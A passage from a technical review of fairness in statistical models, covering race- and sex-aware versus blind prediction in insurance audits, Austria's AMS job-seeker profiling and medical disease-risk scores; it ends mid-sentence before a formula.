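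This multiplier also scales the main sampling-error term in Hou and Zhang's bound on the additional mistakes caused by limited data. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 can therefore make that term ten times larger for a blind classifier. They measure these mistakes against the best classifier that meets the same limit, so the mistakes are in addition to any accuracy lost because of the limit itself.

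### Equal group risk with one shared model

Enforcing mean parity can make the groups' errors less equal. Correcting the best aware model to achieve it adds q²Δ² to group 1's risk and p²Δ² to group 0's. If group 1 makes up 10% of the population and Δ = 1, its risk rises by 0.81, while group 0's rises by 0.01.

A designer who wants to balance the errors of a single shared model can minimise a weighted sum of the two groups' risks, with weight ω on group 1 and 1 − ω on group 0. Fallah and colleagues analyse this approach for linear regression. If β₁ and β₀ are the weight vectors that suit each group best, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the matrices of average products of each group's features, the solution is

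β(ω) = (ωΣ₁ + (1 − ω)Σ₀)⁻¹(ωΣ₁β₁ + (1 − ω)Σ₀β₀).

Raising ω from 0 to 1 moves the model along a path from β₀ to β₁.

For example, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variance 4 in group 1 and variance 1 in group 0. The vectors β₁ and β₀ are a distance of 1 apart, the groups are the same size, and the noise variance is 1 in both. The next table gives each model's position on the path, where 0 is β₀ and 1 is β₁.

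| Weight ω on group 1 | Position | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Weighting the two groups equally favours group 1, because its features vary more and so any error in the model's coefficients raises its risk more. Equalising the risks raises the average by only 0.04, although group 1's risk rises by 0.28 and group 0's falls by 0.20. Separate models would give both groups a risk of 1. Most of the added risk in this example therefore comes from sharing a model rather than from requiring equal errors.

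The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of outcomes where no other model can reduce either group's risk, or the gap between the two risks, without increasing another of these three quantities. With at least two features, the path covers the whole frontier if each group's best model has no higher risk for that group than for the other. This holds whenever the groups have equal noise. More generally, it requires the difference between their noise variances to be no larger than the extra error that the less noisy group would have under the other group's best model.

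If group 1's noise variance in the example is 3 instead of 1, the condition fails. Even at β₁, its own best model, group 1 has a risk of 3, compared with 2 for group 0. Moving past β₁ to position 1.33 narrows the gap from 1 to 0.67 but raises the risk to 3.44 for group 1 and 2.78 for group 0, so few designers would want this model. It is still on the frontier because no linear model has a smaller gap, but no ω between 0 and 1 selects it.

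### How estimation error moves the balance

With limited data, the fitted model deviates from its intended position on the path. Fallah and colleagues show that a small deviation hardly changes the weighted sum of risks, because the intended position minimises that sum, but it can shift risk from one group to the other. In the example with equal noise, suppose ω = 1/2 and sampling error moves the model from position 0.80 to 0.85. The average risk rises from 1.400 to 1.406, while the gap between the groups' risks grows from 0.48 to 0.63.

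Either group may benefit from an error, but the same error cannot benefit both. If a group's features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the designer knows how both groups' features vary, the group's chance of ending up with a lower risk than intended approaches one half in large samples.

On average over many training samples, each group's risk rises by an amount that depends on a shared error in the weights and on how much the group's own features vary. In the example, group 1's expected increase is four times group 0's, regardless of how many training examples came from each group. Collecting more data from group 1 helps both groups by reducing the shared error, but it does not change this ratio.

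If the designer also has to estimate how the features vary, there is an additional error that grows with the squared distance between β₁ and β₀. Sampling the groups more evenly reduces this error, even if one group matters more in the objective. In simulations, estimation error moved the fitted models towards the middle of the frontier, so a designer who chose a very high or very low weight in effect got a less extreme one.

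### When features outnumber examples

These results require at least as many examples from each group as there are features, and the main bounds require at least six times as many. The simulations used 15 features with 30 to 50 examples per group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* therefore does not cover the overparameterised regime.

In that regime, ω can lose its effect because the minimum-norm solution is the same for every ω between 0 and 1. Extra weight on small groups also lost its effect in the large classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues. There is no risk gap on the training data. For new people, the gap depends partly on directions absent from the training data. The theory leaves these out because it assumes that each group's training examples cover every direction.

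Overparameterisation also makes blind parity look cheaper than it is, because m is easy to overestimate. If the features are normally distributed and the designer plugs training averages and covariances into its formula, the average estimate with d features and n examples, n₁ and n₀ of them from the two groups, is

(n − 2)/(n − d − 3) · (m + d/n₁ + d/n₀).

With 100 features, 100 people from each group and a true m of 1, the average estimate of m is about 6.1. For Δ = 1, using this estimate in the formula gives an added error of 0.41, instead of the 1.25 given by the true m.

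When features outnumber examples, some combination of features usually takes one value for everyone in group 1 of the training data and a different value for everyone in group 0. The estimate of m is then infinite, and blind parity appears to add no more error than aware parity. Among new people, that combination varies within each group, so the correction may fail to equalise the groups' average predictions and will add error within each group. A designer needs separate data to measure the true added error. Lin and Booth's method accepts more features than examples, but their formulas for the added error describe large samples, so they do not solve this problem.

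### Measuring a gap with guessed labels

Checking for parity requires knowing each person's group. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, so auditors often estimate it. The most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it using where the applicant lives. A later version also uses first names. US regulators relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers also provide for their use.

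Mislabelling changes the measured gap because, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows, each guessed group mixes members of the true groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, with true average premiums of $100 and $110, and the method mislabels 20% of each group at random. The guessed group 0 contains 400 people from the true group 0 and 100 from group 1, so its average is

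(400 · 100 + 100 · 110)/500 = 102.

By the same calculation, the guessed group 1 averages $108. The measured gap is $6, or 60% of the true gap of $10, although 80% of the labels are correct. In general, the ratio of the measured gap to the true gap is 1 minus the sum of the shares of wrong labels in the two guessed groups, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An insurer that corrected its prices with the same guessed labels would make the true gap harder to see. Lowering every premium in the guessed group 1 by $6 makes the audited gap zero. But the cut applies to 80% of the true group 1 and 20% of the true group 0, so the true gap shrinks by only $3.60, to $6.40. To close it, the insurer would have to lower premiums in the guessed group 1 by another $10.67, which would leave them $10.67 below those in the guessed group 0. The correlation between guessed and true labels is 0.6, so by the formula from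 Hounzinhin and colleagues, the whole correction would add 2.8 times (1/0.36) as much squared error as one made with true labels.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Real labelling errors are not random. The same paper tested the method on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. It matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of their age and sex in their ZIP code. The method labelled 81% of voters correctly. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. However, it labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

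The next table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for their true group, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
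| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Wrong guesses that only mix the groups shrink every gap, and the Black–White gap falls to 64% of its true size. With actual premiums, however, that gap is 29% larger when measured with guessed race than with self-reported race. This is probably because the guess and the premium both depend on ZIP code, so guessed race partly measures neighbourhood. A White voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black and also pays that area's premium, while the reverse happens to a Black voter in a mostly White area.

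Even after adjustment for age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by guessed race. The Asian–White gap was $1.18 by either measure.

These premiums probably exaggerate the upward distortion. They are averages for a standard driver, so racial differences can arise only through ZIP code, age and sex. For an outcome that depends less on location, the shrinkage from mixing might dominate. An auditor who has only guessed labels cannot tell which effect is larger. A trusted third party could instead hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison, so that the insurer or lender never sees those records.

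## Income prediction and job-seeker profiling

Enforcing mean parity on a blind model can add a lot of error. Leaving the attribute out without enforcing parity usually adds much less, and can still narrow the gap between groups. Höltgen and Oliver make the strongest recent case for this approach. They study yes-or-no decisions and measure disparate impact as the selection gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people a model classifies as positive.

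### How one coefficient widens the gap

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up weighted features, as linear regression does, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no. In an aware model, belonging to a group shifts z by the same amount for every member.

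The same shift in z changes a probability more near 0.50 than near 0 or 1. Suppose two people differ only in their group, and the model gives 0.95 to the one in the favoured group and 0.90 to the other. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 2.20, so the group coefficient is about 0.75. Someone in the disfavoured group with a probability of 0.50 has z = 0, so a person in the favoured group with the same features has z = 0.75 and a probability of 0.68. The gap is 18 percentage points for this pair, compared with 5 for the first. If the cut-off is 0.50, everyone in the favoured group who scores between 0.50 and 0.68 passes, while people in the other group with identical features fail.

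Without a penalty, an aware logistic regression still matches each group's average predicted probability to its actual rate in the training data. The selection gap can be wider than the gap in actual rates because a cut-off turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.55 and everyone in the other has 0.45, the actual rates differ by 10 points and the selection rates differ by 100. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the actual rates still differ by 10 points, but the selection rates are equal.

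Höltgen and Oliver prove a general version for any predictor that is calibrated within groups. If the predictor assigns every probability above the cut-off to a larger share of the favoured group than of the other group, and every probability below it to a smaller share, the gap in selection rates is at least as large as the gap in actual rates.

### Education and sex in New York

An example with US census data from New York uses only education and sex to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. Another model uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and so do not have to shift every prediction for a group by the same amount.

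| Model | Accuracy | Degree men need | Degree women need | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 70.0% | Associate's | Master's | 47.7% | 21.2% |
| Aware boosted trees | 70.3% | Bachelor's | Master's | 38.9% | 21.2% |
| Blind logistic regression | 69.9% | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 38.9% | 44.9% |

Dropping sex from the logistic regression changes a 26.5-point gap in men's favour to a 6-point gap in women's favour and lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. Women in the sample are better educated, so the same threshold for both sexes selects more of them. Nationally, though, the share of women who earn $50,000 is 15 points lower than the share of men. Part of the gap in the regression that uses sex comes from the form of logistic regression. The boosted trees also use sex, but their gap is 17.7 points and their accuracy is slightly higher because, unlike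 the logistic regression, they do not lower the education threshold for men to an associate's degree.

Höltgen and Oliver do not report each sex's error, but the table allows a rough estimate. The blind model and the aware trees disagree only about women whose highest degree is a bachelor's. They make up 23.7% of women, or about 11% of everyone if the sexes are split as in the national data. Accepting all of them rather than none lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which implies that about 48% of them earn $50,000 or more. The two aware models disagree only about men with an associate's degree, and the same calculation implies that about 47% of those men earn that much.

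Dropping sex from the logistic regression therefore raises accuracy by about 0.6 points for men and lowers it by about 0.8 points for women. It also changes the kind of error made for women with bachelor's degrees. With sex included, the model wrongly rejects the 48% who earn $50,000, and without it, the model wrongly accepts the other 52%. Both errors count equally towards accuracy, but they have very different consequences for a lender's applicants.

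### Many models with almost the same accuracy

Model multiplicity means that several models can perform a task about equally well yet treat individuals differently. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, call the set of such models a Rashomon set and develop ways to sample from it and find its fairest members. A designer who doesn't compare the models' fairness may pick one that is less fair than an equally accurate alternative, according to *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024). In US law, an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative can also undermine the justification for a practice with a disparate impact.

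Höltgen and Oliver calculate how much two such models can disagree. If a person's chance of a positive outcome is p, reversing the best decision for that person lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is almost zero when p is close to 0.5. For a given loss of accuracy, the model that differs most from the best one therefore reverses the decisions for people whose p is closest to 0.5.

In the earlier example, four equally common types of people have chances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. Reversing the decision for the third type affects a quarter of the population and lowers accuracy by 0.1 · 0.25, or 2.5 points. Reversing the first two types as well lowers it by another 10 points, so a model 12.5 points less accurate than the best one can disagree with it about three quarters of people. An earlier bound by Black and colleagues uses only the smallest distance from 0.5, and for the same loss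 it gives a useless limit of 125% on disagreement.

The selection gaps of two models can differ by at most the share of people whose decisions differ between the models, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. In New York, the blind model and the aware trees reach this limit, because all the changed decisions concern women and go the same way. The limit is higher when the smaller group is a smaller share of the population. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, two models whose decisions differ for 2% of people can have selection gaps that differ by up to 20 points.

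Unlike the many exact fits of an overparameterised model, this multiplicity can persist even with unlimited data, because many people have a nearly even chance of either outcome given their recorded features.

Höltgen and Oliver consider setting the group coefficient in a logistic regression to zero and keeping the other coefficients unchanged, which is the simplest way to move to another model. In the national income data, the coefficient for women is −0.86. Without it, the model would also accept women whose predicted probabilities were between 0.30 and 0.50. These women are 6.9% of all people and about 14% of women, so the gap in acceptance rates between men and women would fall by about 14 points. Höltgen and Oliver describe this as a 64% cut, which implies an original gap of about 23 points, compared with 15 in actual incomes.

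They also state that accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points, but their printed formula gives 9.7. If the predicted probabilities are accurate for these women, the loss is at most 0.4 · 6.9, or about 2.8 points. Their measured results are better evidence of the actual loss in accuracy.

### Results on census and unemployment records

The main experiments use two datasets of US census records and one dataset on unemployed people in Switzerland. For race, Höltgen and Oliver kept only people recorded as white or Black. The models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether someone has a job, and whether an unemployed person will work for at least 6 of the next 24 months.

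| Outcome and attribute | Records | Gap in actual rates (points) | Accuracy, aware logistic | Accuracy, aware trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 1,664,500 | 15 | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| Income, race | 1,445,699 | 14 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| Employment, sex | 3,236,107 | 6 | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Employment, race | 2,796,670 | 6 | 78.1% | 83.2% |
| Swiss job-seekers, sex | 69,372 | 4 | 65.0% | 66.2% |
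| Swiss job-seekers, citizenship | 69,372 | 17 | 65.0% | 66.2% |

In every setting, switching from the aware to the blind model lowered accuracy by less than 1% of its original value, and sometimes accuracy rose. The selection gap fell by roughly 15–80%. It fell most, by about 80%, for logistic regression on income and boosted trees on employment, both with sex as the attribute. With race as the attribute, the gap in the census data fell by around 20%, so most of it remained. The blind income models still received occupation, working hours, marital status and place of birth, any of which could act as a proxy.

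The percentages describe the size of the gap and ignore its direction. In New York, the gap went from 26.5 points in favour of men to 6 points in favour of women, which counts as a 77% cut even though the total swing was 32.5 points. Logistic regression on the employment data also reversed the gap, so women were selected more often than men.

Overparameterisation cannot explain these results. The blind models used 9 to 28 features and tens of thousands of records or more. The boosted models were more flexible, with up to 500 trees of at most 50 leaves each, but every leaf had to cover at least 500 people, so they could not memorise individuals. Höltgen and Oliver also found substantial cuts in the datasets with millions of records, and they infer that the effect does not simply disappear with more data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a model predicts along directions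 absent from its training data.

Höltgen and Oliver also report only overall accuracy and selection rates, so their results don't show what happens to each group's error. Black people make up about 10% of the income records used for race. If accuracy for white people stayed the same, accuracy for Black people could fall by nearly 8 points before overall accuracy fell by 1%. Khani and Liang's experiment with celebrity photographs shows that this is a realistic worry. Höltgen and Oliver advise testing models both with and without sensitive attributes. They warn against dropping the attributes by default, partly because in some medical settings the benefits of using them may outweigh the harms.

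### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would use a statistical model to sort job-seekers into three groups. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) document the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. One logistic regression estimates a person's chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and anyone above 66% goes into group A. Another estimates the chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years, and anyone below 25% goes into group C. Everyone else is in group B.

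The AMS planned to spend most of its training budget on group B. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), the agency reasoned that expensive programmes do little to improve the other two groups' chances. People in group A would probably find work anyway, and people in group C would get cheaper support from an outside organisation. The full system had 96 models, one for each combination of two time horizons, four types of employment record and twelve stages of unemployment.

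The system used sex as an input. The published example equation subtracts 0.14 from a woman's log-odds and another 0.15 if she has care duties, which the system counted only for women. Among people with complete employment records at the start of their unemployment, the system put 5% of women and 3% of men in group C.

The −0.14 coefficient belongs to the short-term equation, which determines who enters group A. Höltgen and Oliver, like many critics, present the 5% as a result of that coefficient, but the 5% refers to group C, which depends on the long-term equation. Holl and colleagues do not print the long-term equation, so their document does not show how much of the difference between 5% and 3% comes from the use of sex.

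At the cut-off for group A, the coefficient may even have helped women get training. To enter group A, a woman needed features that would have given a man a 69% chance of finding work, or 72% if she had care duties. A woman who just missed group A went into group B, where support was greatest. Group A contained 39% of men and 21% of women, and group B about 58% of men and 74% of women. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) similarly argues that the model's biases would in theory bring more support to people at a disadvantage in the job market. That argument fails for people whose low scores put them in group C.

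Holl and colleagues report one kind of error by sex. In group C, 85% of the men and 84% of the women failed to reach 180 days of work. These rates are nearly equal, but a larger share of women than men was in the group. Based on the rounded figures, about 0.8% of all women in this population were in group C but found enough work anyway, compared with about 0.45% of men.

The system never came into regular use. The AMS intended to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court. But the data protection authority banned it in August 2020, mainly because it saw no adequate legal basis for processing the data. A lower court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court relied on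 the advisers' power to overrule the algorithm. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS deleted everything connected with the project in autumn 2020 and that its head, Johannes Kopf, does not intend to revive it.

### The argument from real chances

The AMS defended its use of sex by saying that the predictions reflected people's "real chances" and the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, a model that ignored women's lower chances would be less accurate, and employers are to blame for the difference. The AMS similarly defended counting care duties only for women by saying that its data showed little effect on men. It also said that its own advisers' assessments of job-seekers were more pessimistic than the software's.

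Allhutter and colleagues reply that the predictions can help cause the outcomes they forecast. If people in group C get less support, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on those results. The AMS had cited a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but that policy ended. Allhutter and colleagues also argue that the time horizons, cut-offs and coarse categories were choices that the data did not determine. For example, the model divided all occupations into production and services.

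Höltgen and Oliver add that even if the probabilities are right on average for each sex, the share of each sex below a cut-off depends on how the model spreads its predictions, which differs between equally accurate models. Appealing to real chances therefore cannot justify one particular selection gap. Part of the defence still holds, because a negative coefficient for women may correctly describe an average difference between men and women with otherwise similar records. A model that ignores sex has to leave that difference out or attribute it to other features.

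### A reconstruction with Swiss data

Because the Austrian data were not available, Höltgen and Oliver rebuilt the group C decision with the Swiss records, using the same 25% cut-off. They judged the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who found enough work above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data.

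| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Blind logistic regression | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Aware boosted trees | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Blind boosted trees | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out sex would keep 22 more women in every 1,000 eligible for training and exclude 6 more men in every 1,000. AUROC would fall by 0.003, about as much as it varies between splits.

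Logistic regression has a smaller gap than the trees, so the danger of a single group coefficient does not explain the trees' result. Logistic regression gives few people a prediction below 25%, which leaves little room for a gap. The trees give more people a prediction below 25%, and they can penalise women with particular combinations of other features.

Höltgen and Oliver conclude that a blind model can be fairer and equally efficient, but AUROC is weak evidence of equal efficiency. It summarises how well a model ranks everyone, while the trees place only about 5% of people in group C. A blind model could choose that 5% less accurately with hardly any effect on AUROC. The share of each sex wrongly placed in group C, which we can estimate from the Austrian documentation, would be more informative.

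The reconstruction also lacks Austria's care variable. The AMS recorded care duties only for women, so that entry would have identified everyone who had it as a woman, even in a model without the sex column.

### How the agency uses the score

Whether a low score harms a job-seeker depends on the rule that assigns support based on scores. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, contrast Austria's plan with practice in Flanders, where the employment service uses risk scores to contact high-risk people first. Their simulation of Swiss unemployment did not support the claim that the Austrian rule was more efficient.

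*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) compares the two rules in a toy model. Care duties are correlated with sex and raise the risk of long-term unemployment, while education is unrelated to sex and lowers it. The agency assigns 40% of the unemployed to a programme at random before it adopts any scores. An Austrian-style rule then limits the programme to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, and the gap in re-employment between men and women grows to 17 percentage points. A Flemish-style rule narrows the gap. Neither rule changes the overall re-employment rate much.

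Under the Flemish rule, job seekers with a higher predicted risk get help sooner. In the Swiss reconstruction, the aware trees put more women in the highest-risk group than the blind trees did. An agency that followed the Flemish rule and dropped sex from its model would therefore move some women further back in the queue.

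## Disease risk scores with and without race

Leaving out a sensitive attribute narrowed the selection gap in the income and job-seeker data, with little loss of overall accuracy. In medicine, however, leaving out race can make a model misestimate the risk of a whole group. A disease risk score estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a disease, and doctors typically offer a test or treatment to patients who score above a cut-off. If a score that ignores race is too low for one group, some people in that group miss care that others with the same actual risk receive.

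Most of these models have few features and thousands of patients, so they do not test the effects of overparameterisation. The models without race make errors because their features lack some of the information that race provides, as in the theory of noisy features. More data would not remove these errors.

### Diabetes screening

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used national survey data from 2011 to 2018 on about 18,000 US adults aged 18 to 70. Their blind model estimated the chance of diabetes from age and body mass index, and their aware model also used race and ethnicity.

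The blind model understated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic adults and overstated it for White adults. Among Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White adults with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. The aware model's predictions were close to the actual rates in every group. Giving the blind model more features, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, did not fix the miscalibration.

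To estimate how much these errors harm patients, Coots and colleagues assumed that finding one case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. This matches guidelines that imply a cut-off of about 1.5% risk. Screening someone with risk r then has a net value of 70r − 1 times the cost of a screening. They put that cost at roughly $100, including time off work.

An Asian adult with a predicted risk of 1% and an actual risk of 2% misses a screening with a net benefit of 70 · 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units, or $40. A White adult with a predicted risk of 2% and an actual risk just under 1.5% gets a screening whose benefit almost exactly equals its cost. The blind model overstates that person's risk by about a third but does almost no harm. The last column of the table divides each group's average gain by the share of its members whose decision changes.

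| Group | Same decision from both models | Average gain from using race | Gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 | $48 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | $1 |

The loss is small because it grows roughly with the square of the calibration error. If a model misstates a group's risk by a small amount ε, only people whose risk is within ε of the cut-off get the wrong decision, and each of them loses an amount proportional to their distance from the cut-off. Halving ε halves both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls to a quarter.

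This argument holds only if the cut-off is where benefits and costs balance. Coots and colleagues also consider a budget that covers only the riskiest half of Americans, which puts the cut-off at a risk of about 6%. People near this cut-off would benefit considerably from screening, and using race helps minority groups about ten times as much as it does when benefits and costs balance at the cut-off.

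### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, replaces diabetes with heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It takes established models that use race and, for each patient, averages the predictions over the possible races, weighting each race by its share among people with the same other risk factors. The resulting race-blind scores understate the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black patients and overstate the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian patients.

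The next table gives the results per 10,000 people. One unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it.

| Disease | Care offered | Cut-off | Same decision | Net benefit, blind | Gain from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
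| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease. But the method treats the race-aware models as correct, so it measures how much their predictions differ from those of the race-blind models rather than how well either set matches patients' actual outcomes. The diabetes study is better evidence of miscalibration because it compared both models' predictions with actual rates. A newly trained race-blind model could also do better than an averaged one if it used other features that correlate with race.

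Using race again matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people with the highest heart risk could have statins, the cut-off would be about 12%, and using race would raise the benefit to Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000, from 533. When places are strictly limited, some of that gain is offset by other patients' losses. Suppose a statin goes to someone with a 14% risk instead of someone with an 11% risk. With the balance point at 7.5%, the first person gains 6.5 points and the second loses 3.5, so the total rises by only 3.

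### A breast cancer model retrained without race

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained a model in *Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Advanced Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model Performance*. Their data cover 931,186 women aged 40 to 74 and about 3.3 million screening mammograms, followed by 1,870 advanced cancers. Doctors can use the model to decide who needs yearly mammograms or extra imaging. The table shows results for women screened every year. "Higher risk" combines the model's intermediate and high categories, which together cover roughly the top quarter of predicted risks.

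| | Black, aware | Black, blind | Asian, aware | Asian, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cancers ÷ actual cancers | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Women rated higher risk | 58.5% | 24.1% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Women with advanced cancer rated higher risk | 75.3% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.664 |

The aware model's ratios of 1.00 are expected, since an unpenalised aware logistic regression always matches the group averages in its training data. The blind model's ratio of 0.61 is the important figure. The model predicts 5.1 advanced cancers a year per 10,000 Black women, but the actual number is 8.3.

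Removing race hardly affects how well the model ranks women within each group, as measured by AUROC. It mainly shifts a group's predictions up or down, which changes how many of its members pass the cut-off. With race included, the model finds more of the cancers in Black women, but it also rates many more Black women without cancer as higher risk. The additional women it selects make up about 34% of Black women and have about 28% of the cancers in that group. Their average risk is therefore about four fifths of the average for Black women, but still well above the average for White women.

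Kerlikowske and colleagues conclude that the model should keep race. They did not measure the harms of extra screening or ask where the cut-off should be, so their results show a large calibration error but not how much it harms patients.

### Colorectal cancer recurrence

Good calibration does not guarantee better decisions for every group. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health system who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. They compared two models that predicted whether the colorectal cancer would return within three years, using features such as age, tumour stage and chemotherapy. One model ignored race, and the other included it and let its effect vary with tumour stage. They tested both on patients left out of training.

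For Black patients, the model without race had a calibration slope of 1.51, where 1 is ideal. Its predictions were too close together, overstating low risks and understating high ones. Adding race brought the slope to 1.09, while overall AUROC stayed at 0.75. The next table uses a 5% cut-off, which is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test. The table shows net benefit as a percentage of the highest achievable value.

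| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, blind | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate, blind | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False-positive rate, aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, blind | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
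| Net benefit, aware | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Net benefit, monitoring everyone | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Including race in the model reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but increased them among White patients. It also widened the largest gap in false-positive rates between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues emphasise that including race made the model fairer on several measures, including calibration and missed recurrences. But net benefit fell for White and Black patients, and for Hispanic patients both models did worse than monitoring everyone.

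A 5% cut-off implies that one missed recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms. By the rates in the table, adding race led the model to miss about 10 more recurrences among White patients and avoid about 100 false alarms. This left White patients worse off, because 10 missed recurrences are as bad as 190 false alarms. The figures also mean that roughly 9% of the White patients who dropped below the cut-off had a recurrence, although the race-aware model put their risk under 5%.

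These groups are small, so the fall in missed recurrences from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients represents about five people. Khor and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, and AUROC fell in all four groups, most in the minority groups. They attribute the lack of benefit to small samples.

### Family history that predicts cancer in only one group

A model can also use race to account for differences in how reliable another feature is. *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) uses data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. It predicts colorectal cancer over ten years from about a dozen features, including whether a close relative had the disease. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants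 (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often did not know, although their cancer rate was slightly higher.

Among White participants of the same age, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants, it left the odds almost unchanged, multiplying them by 0.98. The blind model had to use one figure for everyone, 1.26, which understates the importance of family history for White participants and overstates it for Black participants. The aware model used 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also gave Black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of White participants without one.

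In a test set of half the participants, adding race raised AUROC from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and left it almost unchanged for White participants. The effect on selection was larger. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the blind model and 74.4% under the aware model. Based on the study's cancer rates, they accounted for about 72% of the cancers. Most of the increase in their share of the high-risk half probably comes from the factor of 1.38, since 93% of participants reported no family history.

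Zink and colleagues name under-reporting by Black participants as an important cause, but it seems too weak to explain the result alone. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants truly had a family history and that it raised their odds as much as it did for White participants. Fewer than 3% of those who reported none would then have an unreported history, and the factor for Black participants would still be about 1.7, well above 1.29, the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval. Either many of the reported histories must also be wrong, or something else must weaken the link. The aware model helps in both cases because it estimates how well the recorded answer predicts cancer in each group.

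### When using group attributes makes predictions worse

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for the "fair use" of group attributes. Let R_g be the error for group g, let h₀ be the blind model, and let h_g be the aware model when members report their group truthfully. Then, for every group g and every other group g′:

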